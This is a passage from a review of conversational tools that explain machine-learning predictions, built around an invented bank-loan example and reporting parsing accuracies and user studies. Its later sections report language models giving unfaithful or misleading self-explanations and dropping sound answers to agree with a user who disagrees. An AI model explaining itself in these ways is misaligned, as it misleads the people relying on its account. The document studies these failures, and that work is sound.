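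The tool uses two operations to interpret follow-up questions. "Previous filter" retrieves the cases the user last selected, and "previous operation" retrieves what the tool last did with them. An analyst at the bank might ask about applicants with two missed payments, then which inputs matter most "for them", and then how often the model is wrong "about them". For the second question, the tool reuses the filter from the first. For the third, it looks back to the second, finds only another "previous filter" there, and so goes back to the first question for the original selection.

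TalkToModel also chooses between explanations. When a user asks which inputs matter most, it computes several feature attributions and adds random noise to the inputs that each one ranks highest. It keeps the attribution for which this noise changes the prediction most, unless the user has requested a particular method. It then inserts the results into prepared sentences, which keeps the wording from adding claims that the calculation doesn't support.

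To test the translation, Slack and colleagues wrote 50 questions for each of three datasets and had crowd workers reword them. The table shows how often the best language model got the whole parse right. Questions are "familiar" if their combination of operations also appeared in the training examples, and "new" if it did not.

| Dataset | Familiar | New | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 74.6% | 44.6% | 63.5% |
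| Reoffending | 76.9% | 24.1% | 66.4% |
| Diabetes | 84.4% | 51.2% | 76.8% |

The tool therefore misread at least a quarter of the questions in two of the datasets and almost a quarter in the third. It had the most trouble with new combinations, which are likely in a long conversation where people keep adding conditions.

Slack and colleagues also compared TalkToModel with a dashboard that offered similar explanations through tabs and charts. They tested 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no machine learning experience, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Each participant used both tools, answering five multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model with each.

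| Group and measure | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: correct among those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine learning group: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine learning group: correct among those answered | 62.5% | 100% |

Participants also worked faster with TalkToModel, taking a median of 76 seconds per question compared with 159 with the dashboard. Part of TalkToModel's advantage was that information was easier to find. Almost half of the mistakes with the dashboard were on two questions about the most important inputs for one prediction, which took several steps to look up. Although the machine learning group made no mistakes with TalkToModel, only 54% said they would be more likely to use it in future. One of them preferred to look at the data directly.

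Slack and colleagues found that the tool's conversational part failed to resolve only six of more than 1,000 messages. The study's questions probably made the task easy, which may explain why this result seems at odds with the parsing results. One question, for example, was whether glucose was more important than age for data point 49. A participant could type that almost unchanged, and the tool could interpret it without the conversation history.

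### Where the older tools lose the thread

*SimXAI* gives an example of TalkToModel misreading "it". A user asks a diabetes model what would happen if a patient's glucose were 50, and the tool replies that the patient would still probably not have diabetes. The user then asks, "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel leaves glucose at 50, sets the body mass index to 105 and predicts diabetes. With glucose at 105, the model would still have predicted no diabetes.

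To interpret this follow-up correctly, the tool had to identify "it" as glucose and recognize that 105 replaced 50 instead of adding a second change. TalkToModel got both wrong. Its two operations for follow-ups retrieve a whole selection or a whole calculation, but "it" referred to one input inside a calculation.

InterroLang (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is an adaptation of TalkToModel for text classifiers. It stores earlier operations and the number of the example under discussion, so it can link "it" or "this sample" to the text that the user last asked about. It asks for clarification when several types of question seem likely or when it can't identify a necessary detail, such as which text the user means.

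The tool's best parser correctly interpreted 79% to 84% of the questions that study participants typed. Ten students rated the answers, and they rated free-text reasons higher than counterfactual explanations, which they found helpful in only 27% of ratings. The software that generated the counterfactuals often couldn't find a change that altered the prediction.

In a second test, six people guessed the classifier's predictions after seeing one or more explanations. They were right 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the type of explanation, and needed about four turns on average. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that dialogue helped people predict the output better than single explanations did. But the test had no group that saw only one explanation, and four of the six participants were among the paper's authors. Participants also saw the explanations in random order and could choose only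 when to stop, so they weren't asking their own follow-up questions.

A tool with a clarification step may still use it badly. *SimXAI* describes an older loan chatbot, XAgent, which told a user "You will not get the loan". When the user asked "Why?", XAgent said it wasn't sure it had understood and offered a list of possible questions. In another example, InterroLang had just predicted a text's label but didn't understand a question about how to change it. These cases were chosen to show where earlier tools fail, so they don't show how often such failures occur.

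### How SimXAI handles a question

SimXAI replaces the grammar and sentence templates with a single language model that can call functions. Each function is a piece of software with a defined task and a plain-language description of what it does and what information it needs. One of SimXAI's 11 functions returns a prediction, and the other ten answer explanation questions, such as "why not" and "what if" questions. The host system still computes the explanations.

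Given a question, the dialogue history and the descriptions, the model follows these steps:

1. Decide whether the question needs a function. If not, answer it directly.
2. Select a function.
3. Extract the information it needs, called its arguments, from the question and the history.
4. If an argument is missing, search the history for it.
5. If it isn't there, ask the user and add the reply to the history.
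6. Run the function once the arguments are complete.
7. Write an answer based on the question, the history and the function's output.

For "What if I clear them?", the model would select the "what if" function. This function needs a complete case, so the model would have to combine the applicant's income and debt ratio from the conversation history with the new value for missed payments. If the history didn't include an applicant, the model should ask whose application the user means.

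The first step carries a risk because a language model that explains what a debt ratio is without calling a function may give a general definition that differs from the bank's.

The developers tested the model on four sets of questions to see whether it selects the right function. Another language model, GPT-5.1, generated the longer conversations, and five members of the research group gave them an average realism rating of 3.75 out of 5.

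| Test | Questions | Correct function |
|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 462 | 86% |
| 10 short conversations | 26 | 88% |
| 4 longer conversations about sentiment | 40 | 92.5% |
| 4 longer conversations about heart rate | 31 | 96% |

*SimXAI* suggests that accuracy is higher in conversations because context helps the model work out what users want. That is possible, but the sets contain different questions, and one mistake in the smallest set changes that set's accuracy by about four percentage points. GPT-5.1 also wrote some of the conversations from descriptions of SimXAI's functions, which may have made those questions easier to match to the functions.

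A larger problem is that the score counts only the choice of function, not its arguments. A tool that selected "what if" but changed body mass index instead of glucose would get full marks. Language models still struggle with requests that need several such details, according to *CoXQL* (2024), a dataset of explanation requests that supplied some of the single questions.

Another test comes closer to measuring how well the tool uses the conversation history. Human judges read its answers to questions that depended on earlier turns and found that 91% of the answers in the sentiment conversations and 95% in the heart rate conversations used those turns coherently.

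A language model now writes the answers, so it can also misreport a result, an error that TalkToModel's fixed sentences largely prevent. The developers tested for this with 71 questions and found that 93.6% of the answers about sentiment and 91.5% of those about heart rate preserved what the function returned. They didn't test whether the explanations themselves were right about the model.

### The 30-person study

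The SimXAI developers then connected their language model to TalkToModel's diabetes model and explanation methods. Thirty people without specialist knowledge used both the original tool and the new version, in random order, and answered up to nine multiple-choice questions with each. Some questions, such as what the model would predict "if it is decreased" to a given value, depended on earlier ones.

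| Measure | TalkToModel | With SimXAI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, leaving out "unable to answer" | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Correct, counting "unable to answer" as wrong | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Turns per conversation | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Turns per correct answer | 2.70 | 1.32 |
| Minutes per conversation | 7.4 | 5.8 |

Participants also rated the new version higher for keeping track of the conversation (4.37 out of 5, compared with 3.13), and 24 of the 30 preferred it overall. Both versions had the same explanations available, so this is good evidence that better interpretation of questions matters.

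But the study compares two conversational layers, so it doesn't show how well people would have done with no conversation at all. It also doesn't show that the design caused the improvement, because SimXAI's language model was larger and newer than those TalkToModel used for parsing and might have improved the older design too. For many of the questions, participants had to look up a fact, such as a patient's value for one input, which takes less understanding than judging whether a prediction is sound.

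TalkToModel had done much better in its developers' study, where healthcare workers were right on 91.8% of the questions they answered. Both studies used the same diabetes dataset and left out questions that participants couldn't answer. They differed in both participants and questions, and the later study's questions tested follow-ups directly.

### When a tool drops an earlier change

Even when every argument is present, a follow-up question can have two meanings. Suppose the applicant asks "What if I clear the missed payments?", learns that the score would be 54, and then asks, "And with no debt?"

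| Interpretation | Missed payments | Debt ratio | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first change | 0 | 0 | 40 + 20 − 0 − 0 = 60 | Approval |
| Drop the first change | 2 | 0 | 40 + 20 − 16 − 0 = 44 | Refusal |

"And" suggests that the applicant wants to keep the first change, but they may be comparing two separate options. If they meant both changes and the tool reports 44, they may give up on a combination that would have got them approved. If they meant only paying off the debt and the tool reports 60, they may pay it off and still be refused.

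SimXAI's procedure doesn't reliably catch this problem, because it asks the user only if an argument is missing, and both interpretations supply a complete case. InterroLang's check for several likely types of question wouldn't help either, since both interpretations are "what if" questions. SimXAI's parsing test would count either interpretation as a success, as long as the tool selected the correct function.

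A fixed rule would also misinterpret some questions. A tool that always kept earlier changes would interpret this question correctly if the applicant meant both changes, but not if they were comparing options. A second value for the same input should usually replace the first, as in the glucose example. Words such as "instead" and "as well" can make the meaning clear when people use them.

The tool would do better to calculate both scores before replying. It should ask which question the applicant means if the wording is ambiguous and the answers lead to different decisions, as they do here. If the applicant had asked about a debt ratio of 20, the scores would be 56 and 40, and the bank would refuse the loan either way. The tool could then say so and give both scores, without asking the applicant to clarify.

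With only two possibilities, a tool could also give both answers here: "Without debt, you would score 44 and be refused. If your missed payments were also gone, you would score 60 and be approved." That becomes impractical in longer conversations. After changes to five different inputs, the user may want to keep or drop each one, which gives 32 possible combinations. It would be better to display the current changes and let the user remove any of them.

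### Showing how the tool understood a question

Some tools already show users how they have interpreted a question. *ECHO* (Vanbrabant, Eerlings and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool in which language models propose a sequence of functions that the user can edit before it runs. If the sequence includes a prediction, the tool also lists the input values it has taken from the question, and the user can correct them or fill in blanks. In the loan example, this list would show the applicant whether the tool had used 0 or 2 as the number of missed payments.

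The developers demonstrated ECHO on a film recommender, a heart disease model and a model of student performance. To change a film's rating, for instance, ECHO looked up the film's number and passed it to the rating function. It also made mistakes, such as failing to predict that raising a person's blood pressure would change the heart disease model's prediction. ECHO should have been able to determine this beforehand from the model's decision tree.

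Vanbrabant and colleagues ran these demonstrations without editing any of ECHO's plans, so we don't know whether users would have spotted such problems. They also report that the same plan can produce a good answer on one run and a wrong or unhelpful one on another, so checking the plan would not catch every mistake.

*Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) presents a September 2026 tool for energy forecasts as an improvement on TalkToModel. The tool writes out in ordinary language what it is about to do. In one test, the user displayed record 38 and then asked, "What is the prediction and how to change it?" The correct response called two functions for record 38, one for the prediction and one for a counterfactual explanation.

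This test compared the whole function call with the expected one, which SimXAI's parsing score did not do. The best of four language models got 93% or 94% right on two overlapping sets of 100 questions, while the weakest results were 74%. So the choice of language model makes a large difference even when the design stays the same. Krjutškov and colleagues compare their best result with TalkToModel's 76.8%, but the figures come from different questions and datasets.

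Three energy specialists also tried the tool and a dashboard. They answered all 15 questions correctly with the conversational tool and 14 with the dashboard. Everyone used the dashboard first, so practice may have helped them with the conversational tool. They rated the conversational tool easier to use, but the study didn't test whether they could recognise a misinterpreted question from the tool's description of what it was about to do.

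### Questioning language models

The same pipeline can help people examine language models. *LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) uses a single language model to carry out the original task, interpret questions about its own behaviour and choose an explanation method. A user can ask which words influenced an answer, request a counterfactual version of the text or have the model write a reason for its answer. The tool may also suggest a next step, such as asking for a written reason after seeing the most influential words.

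LLMCheckup interprets a question in two stages, first selecting an operation and then filling in details such as the example number and the attribution method. The largest model tested interpreted 88% of questions correctly this way, compared with 67% when the developers restricted its output to a grammar. The developers did not run a user study, so the evidence covers how well models match questions to methods but not whether people learned anything from the answers.

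*KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that can instead make up missing information. In one example, a user asks how a model connects the word "she" with other words but doesn't provide a sentence. The tool invents one about a woman called Maria who goes to the library, then displays the connections. That may be fine for someone exploring how the model works, but anyone investigating a particular output needs the sentence that produced it, just as someone asking about a loan decision needs an explanation based on the actual applicant.

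When the user next asks whether the model has a gender bias, KnowThyself treats this as a new task rather than a follow-up and switches to bias tests. This matters because a tool can also carry over too much from the earlier conversation. Prasai and colleagues demonstrate these two cases but don't measure how often the tool chooses correctly.

*SimXAI*'s rule is to ask only for missing information, while the tool in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) is also instructed to ask about ambiguity. The tool, InterpAgent, finds and describes patterns in a model's internal values. Its written instructions are to ask for missing files and, if the available files would allow either of two analyses, to ask which one the user wants. The instructions alone don't show how reliably the tool follows them.

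Users can also run such methods without a conversation. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) is a browser tool that displays the words closest to a model's intermediate states. It also lets users enter two slightly different prompts and test which parts of the model affect its answer. In the study, 21 of 32 people using PatchLens wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of 29 in the comparison group, and PatchLens users found the work less mentally demanding. Because users enter the prompts themselves, the tool doesn't have to infer which text they mean. Participants attributed the remaining difficulties to the interface rather than the material.

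Activation oracles change the pipeline more radically. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains one language model to answer ordinary questions about another model's internal values, or activations. The oracle receives the activations and the question, then writes an answer directly. Choosing a method, running it and wording the result become a single step, so there is no separate tool output to compare with the answer.

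That makes its mistakes harder to detect. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that current oracles make things up and give vague answers. The paper's new training method made them more pleasant to use but only slightly more capable. It is also hard to tell whether an oracle has read something about the model's internal state or has reconstructed the original text from the activations and answered from that.

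*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between information present in the activations and information an oracle can put into words, so something may be present even if the oracle doesn't mention it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that the answers are plain sentences with no sign of how certain they are. Someone deciding whether to ask a follow-up question therefore can't tell from the wording which answers need checking.

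## Keeping a series of answers consistent and true to the model

Suppose the refused applicant asks twice why the score is 38. The bank's tool first answers that missed payments lowered the score most, then that income did. The answers differ because the tool used a different reference case each time, even though it interpreted the question correctly both times and neither the model nor the application changed.

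### Two correct answers that seem to conflict

The second reference case has an income of 90, one missed payment and a debt ratio of 20, so it scores 40 + 45 − 8 − 4 = 73. The applicant is now 35 points behind instead of 28.

| Input | Share compared with the 66-point case | Share compared with the 73-point case |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −10 | −25 |
| Missed payments | −16 | −8 |
| Debt ratio | −2 | −2 |
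| Total | −28 | −35 |

Both attributions are correct. The applicant earns 20 thousand less than the first reference case and has two more missed payments, but earns 50 thousand less than the second and has only one more missed payment. Someone told only the top factor in each answer will probably conclude that one of the answers is wrong.

A different reference case can even reverse the sign of an input's share. Compared with someone whose debt ratio is 40, the applicant's ratio of 30 adds 2 points. Sarpong and Commey describe earlier research in which two common choices of reference gave opposite signs to most inputs' shares, for the same model and case. They count this as a failure only if researchers don't state which reference they used, or present their result as the only right one.

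### Where conflicts come from

Bove's (2023) doctoral thesis on explanation interfaces, *Conception et évaluation d’interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique*, distinguishes three kinds of conflict: within one explanation, between explanations of similar cases, and between explanation methods.

One conflict within an explanation came from a car insurance model that set a price for a 52-year-old mother and her 21-year-old daughter. SHAP attributed a large share of the price to the mother's age and almost none to the daughter's, although one would expect the inexperienced driver to matter more. Bove suggests that the two ages were correlated and that SHAP had attributed the effect of the daughter's age to the mother's.

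Counterfactual explanations can conflict too. In a loan study for the thesis, software produced 23 alternative changes for one refused applicant, some raising the applicant's savings and others lowering them. Fifteen participants thought they could combine changes from different alternatives. One proposed borrowing less, finding a new job and waiting ten years, each taken from a different alternative. Still, participants who saw all the alternatives answered an average of 5.14 of seven comprehension questions correctly, compared with 4.16 for those who saw only one. Telling people that the alternatives are separate is therefore better than hiding all but one.

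Explanations of similar cases can differ because the model treats the cases differently. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) points out that they can also differ by chance, because many methods generate random data. Such a method can give two different explanations for the same case.

Explanation methods often conflict in practice. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed had met conflicting explanations in their daily work. The same research compared six attribution methods on four tasks. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both ranked the inputs in the same order.

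*GRANITE* (2026) names two main sources of such disagreement. The first is how methods handle inputs that change each other's effects, but the bank's model has no such inputs. The second is how methods handle correlated inputs, which could affect the bank. Suppose people with low incomes tend to have high debt ratios. One method might credit income only with its direct effect on the score. Another might also credit income with part of the debt ratio's effect, because a low income makes a high debt ratio more likely.

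A tool can't simply pick the most faithful method, because measures of faithfulness to the model often disagree. According to Sarpong and Commey, a method that ranks highest on one measure often ranks lowest on another. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that a finding about stability applies only to the method tested, and that nobody should assume other methods agree. *XALIGN* (2026) treats disagreement between methods as a source of insight into the model. A bank analyst who noticed that two methods differed on income might discover that income is correlated with debt, but the applicant would probably just be confused.

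### When an answer doesn't fit an earlier one

People expect an explanation to still hold later. *Maintaining Coherence in Explainable AI* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who calls a Fiat 500 a good car because it is small and later wants a Humvee. The two views may be compatible, for instance if he needs a small car only for parking at work, but he now has to explain how.

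They define this kind of conflict by treating an explanation as a rule that can be applied to other cases. If *e* is the explanation for case X, then *e*[Y] is the decision it would imply for case Y. An apparent conflict arises if the actual decision for Y differs from *e*[Y]. Suppose the bank tells the applicant, "We refused you because you missed two payments." A neighbour has also missed two payments and has the same debt ratio, but earns 84 thousand and gets the loan with a score of exactly 60. The explanation implied a refusal for the neighbour too, because it left out income.

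Explanations can also conflict when a changed model makes the same decision for different reasons. If the bank's retrained model subtracts 10 points for each missed payment, the applicant scores 34 and still doesn't get the loan. But missed payments now have a share of −20 instead of −16, with the same reference case. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines a similar problem and finds that SHAP attributions can disagree between different models that make the same predictions.

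Dix and colleagues suggest four ways to deal with conflicts. The examples in the table are about an applicant who returns after the bank has retrained its model.

| Strategy | What the bank could do |
|---|---|
| Highlight | Point out that the new answer differs from the earlier one |
| Explain | Add that it has retrained the model and that each missed payment now costs 10 points |
| Constrain | Train the new model to agree with earlier explanations, for example by adding artificial cases that follow them |
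| Ensure | Use an earlier explanation as the decision rule for all cases close to the one it explained |

Enforcing consistency can change decisions as well as explanations. Under the retrained model, an applicant who had reached the promised income of 84 scored only 56. This applicant would get the loan if the bank kept the old explanation as a rule, and if that rule covered incomes as far from 40 as 84. That seems fair to someone who relied on the bank's advice. But the old rule would then decide some applications and the new model others, depending on whether someone similar had once asked for an explanation. The old rule may also be less accurate than the new model.

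Dix and colleagues acknowledge that neighbouring rules can overlap and imply different decisions. They didn't test any of the strategies with users, and they leave contrastive explanations, such as the two attributions of the loan score, for later work.

### What a tool should keep fixed and disclose

For most conversations, highlighting and explaining a difference is enough, provided that the tool doesn't create needless differences. Unless the user asks for a change, it should keep the following the same:

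- the version of the model
- the case, including any changes the user wants to keep
- the output it explains, such as the score or the decision
- the reference case
- the explanation method and its settings

The tool also has to store these details with each answer in the dialogue history. *On Interactive Explanations as Non-Monotonic Reasoning* (2022) describes a similar system, in which each explanation draws on earlier inputs and outputs.

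Each answer should state its reference case. The bank's tool could write: "Compared with an applicant who scores 73, your income accounts for 25 of the 35 points you are behind. The earlier answer compared you with someone who earned less but had missed no payments."

Keeping the settings fixed can also hide how unstable an explanation is. If a method draws random data, a tool can reuse the same draw and give the same answer, even though another draw would have put a different factor first. It would be more honest to run the method several times and say when the order of the factors isn't reliable. Bove and colleagues note that some researchers already treat instability as a measure of uncertainty that could help users.

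They also warn that an organisation can choose the explanation that suits it best. If the bank's reference case had two missed payments, the applicant's own missed payments would get a share of 0. The bank could pick that reference to hide how heavily it penalises missed payments, and the attribution would still be correct. The bank should therefore say why it chose its reference case and let applicants choose another.

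### Reading too much into an explanation

A clearly labelled attribution can still mislead someone who uses it to answer a different question. Xuan and colleagues call an explanation "leaky" when people can't tell what follows from it without knowing details it leaves out.

The interviewees treated attributions as advice on what to change and counterfactual explanations as a list of the most important inputs. They also drew the unsupported conclusions below. The curves show how one applicant's score changes with a single input.

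| Explanation | What participants tried to infer from it | Participants (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Whether an input's current value had raised or lowered the score | 4 |
| Counterfactual | Whether changing an input further would keep moving the score the same way | 1 |
| Curves | Which inputs had mattered most to the current score | 9 |
| Curves | Whether an input's current value had raised or lowered the score | 6 |
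| Curves | How other applicants' scores would change | 9 |

Participants usually ranked the inputs by how steep their curves were. At the invented bank, missed payments have the steepest line, because each one lowers the score by 8 points, while an extra thousand of income raises it by half a point. Yet income has the largest attribution when the reference case scores 73, because an attribution depends on how far the applicant is from the reference case as well as on the slope of the curve, which shows what a change in the input would do.

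Some conclusions are true even though they go beyond what the explanation supports. Every applicant at the bank loses 8 points per missed payment, so it would be correct to assume that the applicant's curves also apply to the neighbour. In a model where inputs interact, the same assumption could be wrong, and the curves would look the same to the reader.

When participants later saw all three explanations together, some used one explanation to confirm a misreading of another. One participant had ranked the inputs by their curves, and because the attribution seemed to match that ranking, took this as proof that curves show importance. Another couldn't make sense of the attribution and relied on the curves alone. An ordinary chatbot, which answered each question with a suitable explanation, didn't reliably help either. One participant still believed that a counterfactual explanation lists the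 most important inputs after reading an attribution, because the chatbot had supplied the right information without explaining what was wrong with the first interpretation.

### How Explanation Navigator corrects a misreading

Xuan and colleagues therefore turned to research on misconceptions. It has found that people are more likely to give up a false belief when a text states the belief, explains why it is wrong and offers a correct alternative. Their chatbot, Explanation Navigator, does something similar. Suppose the applicant is looking at the bank's attribution and asks, "So what should I change?" The chatbot would take four steps:

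1. Identify what the applicant wants to know, which is how to get approved.
2. Check whether the attribution can answer that, using a stored description of its purpose, how it works and what it can't show.
3. Explain the mismatch, for example by saying that the shares compare the applicant with someone who scores 66 and don't show the effect of a change.
4. Provide a counterfactual explanation and say why it fits the question.

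If the current explanation covers the question, the chatbot answers directly. A language model interprets the question and words the reply, while separate software computes the explanations. The researchers checked 100 of the participants' questions and found that the language model had chosen a suitable tool for 83.

The online experiment with 316 people compared three groups. The first saw only an explanation with a short description. The second also used a chatbot that stopped after step 3, and the third used the full Explanation Navigator. Within each group, about half saw feature attributions and the others saw curves.

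Participants first studied two sample applicants, and those with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each. Then they lost access to it and answered five questions about each of two new applicants:

- Which two factors had the biggest impact on the score?
- Did the current value of a particular factor raise or lower the score?
- Would increasing that factor raise or lower the score?
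- What could the applicant change to get a score of 50?
- Does a pattern seen for this applicant hold for others too?

All ten questions had the option "cannot tell from this explanation", which was the correct answer to six of them. The table shows how often participants chose it for those six.

| Condition | Attribution | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that states the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
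| Full Explanation Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

All the differences between conditions are statistically significant. The chatbots do not seem to have simply taught people to choose "cannot tell" more often, because that should have lowered accuracy on the four questions that the explanation did answer, and accuracy on those questions rose. Among people who saw attributions, it rose from 67.6% to 79.2% with the limited chatbot and 80.4% with the full one. Among people who saw curves, the full chatbot raised it by 13.4 percentage points.

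The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from explaining the mismatch. Measuring that would require a group whose chatbot gave the second explanation without commenting on the first, and Xuan and colleagues tested such a chatbot only in the nine interviews. People with a chatbot also read that their goal was to find out what the explanation could and couldn't show, and they spent about six minutes longer on the study. These differences alone may have made them more alert to the limits. The test came straight after the practice, so it is unclear how long the improvement lasts.

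When the chatbot stated the limits without offering an alternative, people who saw attributions rated them as less detailed than the group without a chatbot did. The full version avoided this, which is a reason to keep the "What would get me approved?" button next to the bank's warning about its attribution. Even then, some applicants will misread the shares, since participants with the full version still missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

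### When a language model explains itself

In Explanation Navigator, other software works out why an applicant got a score, so the language model doesn't have to. But people also ask chatbots to explain their own answers, and the explanation they get, called a self-explanation, is more text from the same model.

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a language model that reads applications and refuses one "because of the two missed payments". The applicant asks whether a clean record would have been enough, and the model's answer is yes. The applicant then asks how to get the missed payments removed from the record. If the first answer was wrong, the applicant may spend months on a correction that makes no difference. *SimXAI*'s check that worded answers preserve what a function returned can't catch this error, because no function returned a result to compare with the answer.

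*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt self-explanations. They are unlikely to come from genuine introspection, and a model may give a coherent but misleading reason because of bias, fabrication or a tendency to please the user. Asking for an explanation can also change how well the model performs the task being explained.

One way to test a self-explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models this way, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Another model saw the question and answer, then predicted how the first model would answer a similar case that differed in one or two details. It made this prediction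 once without the explanation and once with it.

The researchers measured what share of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 ÷ 20 = 30%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations misled the predictor on average.

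Across 7,000 pairs of cases, gains ranged from 11% to 37% depending on the model. They were highest for questions about diabetes (43%) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6%). Some of the shortfall from 100% is due to chance, because a model can answer the same question differently on another run. But for one model with a gain of 35.6%, a predictor that always gave the model's most likely answer would have reached 77.8%, so a large gap remains even after allowing for chance.

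Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictor models made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue.

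Mayne and colleagues also replaced each self-explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were more useful, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. The small difference also means that most of the gain came from information another model could supply without access to how the first model reached its answer.

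Self-explanations can help people as well as predictor models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), the explanations made human participants more accurate at predicting a model's answers, but also more confident, which is a risk when an explanation is misleading. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers had altered the test questions.

### Why agreement between answers is weak evidence

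In the study by Mayne and colleagues, each model explained an answer once. A person in a conversation can ask again, and may take a consistent series of answers as a sign that the explanation is true.

When a model writes its third answer in a conversation, its input includes the first two, and it can repeat them whether or not they are right. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) points out that consistency, plausibility and faithfulness are separate qualities. An explanation can be consistent and convincing without matching what the model computed.

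Hearing the same explanation twice may be only weak evidence that it is right. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of a model's first explanations are right. When asked again, the model repeats a right explanation 95% of the time and a wrong one 90% of the time. If the applicant hears the same explanation twice, the chance that it is right rises from 50% to about 51%.

A better check is to compare the explanation with what the model does. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains models to describe themselves more accurately, and requires their descriptions to match their behaviour across separate contexts. The model describes its behaviour without seeing it, and behaves without seeing the description. At the bank, the tool could resubmit the application in a new conversation, without the missed payments, and check whether the model approves it. If an explanation starts with a 50% chance of being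 right, and right explanations pass this test 90% of the time and wrong ones 30% of the time, passing raises that chance to 75%.

Dix and colleagues review research in which language models abandoned sound reasoning because a user disagreed or reworded a question, and then justified the wrong answer. If the applicant insists that income must have been the problem, the model may agree, and its later answers may then be consistent with that mistake.

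Even neutral follow-ups can change a model's answers. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) tracked models' answers over ten turns of simple follow-up prompts. GPT-4o's accuracy on mathematics questions drifted, while the smaller GPT-4.1-nano's rose on a difficult exam. The study tested answers to exam questions rather than explanations, and the models are now old, but the result is still a reason not to treat a changed answer as proof that the first was wrong or the second right.

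### When a simplified answer is good enough

One might reply that no readable explanation of a complex model is completely faithful, so an explanation should be judged by whether it serves the person's purpose. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) treats complete faithfulness as an unreasonable goal and proposes testing explanations for coherence instead. According to the paper, a contradiction isn't a failure in itself, because people revise their picture of a system over several explanations.

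Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, go further and argue that an explanation can be useful without access to the model, as long as people can act on it. They also know that false answers can be convincing. When they asked ChatGPT to summarise one of their own papers, it added a third dimension to a framework that had two, and one of them almost missed the mistake. They suggest breaking such a question into smaller ones whose answers the user can check more easily. If those answers are wrong, the user has reason to distrust the answer to the original question.

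The reply works best when someone can test the answer against the result that matters. A loan applicant who is told that an income of 84 would be enough can use that advice without knowing the bank's formula. However the bank arrived at the advice, it can enter that income into its current model to confirm the approval.

However, a simplification that works for one question can leave out something the next one needs. To explain why the score is 38 rather than 66, the bank could fairly tell the applicant that missed payments and income account for 26 of the 28 points, and leave out the debt ratio. But if the applicant then asks how to get approved without earning more, the answer is to have the missed payments removed and pay off all debts, and the summary doesn't mention debt. A tool that shortens an answer should keep the full result and return to it when the question changes.

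The reply doesn't hold for people who need to know how a decision was actually made, such as an applicant contesting a refusal or a regulator looking for discrimination. GPT-5.2's principle of not taking active measures was short, clear and easy to accept, but it gave no indication that swapping men and women changed the decision.

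## Whether answering follow-up questions improves understanding and decisions

Practitioners who use explanation methods say they want to ask follow-up questions, but this doesn't show that asking them helps. Studies of tools that answer such questions measure four outcomes, and a tool can improve one without improving the others.

| Outcome | What a study of the invented bank might measure |
|---|---|
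| Satisfaction | Whether applicants find the tool useful and easy to use |
| Felt understanding | Whether applicants say they understand the refusal |
| Tested understanding | Whether applicants know that clearing the missed payments would not be enough |
| Quality of decisions | Whether the bank's employees notice when the model is wrong |

An applicant may enjoy using the bank's chatbot and feel sure they understand the refusal, yet wrongly believe that clearing the missed payments would get the loan approved. The study of the loan chatbot with prepared follow-ups measured users' satisfaction but did not test their understanding.

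Tests of understanding also differ in whether people take them during or after using the tool. TalkToModel's users answered questions with the tool open, so a correct answer may only mean that they looked up a fact. In four of the six studies below, people no longer had the tool when they took the test. All six studies also include a version without conversation, unlike the *SimXAI* user study.

### When a conversation adds information

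In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) tested 120 university students and staff, who saw explanations of image-recognition models. The explanations came from either LIME or Grad-CAM, which both highlight the parts of an image that influenced the model.

In each of five test questions, three models gave a picture the same label, but their explanations differed. Participants had to choose the model that would be most accurate on new pictures. For example, a model that recognised a Siamese cat by its head and body was a better choice than one that also relied on the background.

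Half of the participants then discussed an explanation in a text chat for an average of 15 minutes. They believed they were talking to an AI system, but a human expert wrote the replies. The other half had 15 minutes to read the explanation on their own. Everyone then retook the test and rated their understanding on a seven-point scale.

| Explanation and group | Correct before | Correct after | Felt understanding before | Felt understanding after |
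|---|---|---|---|---|
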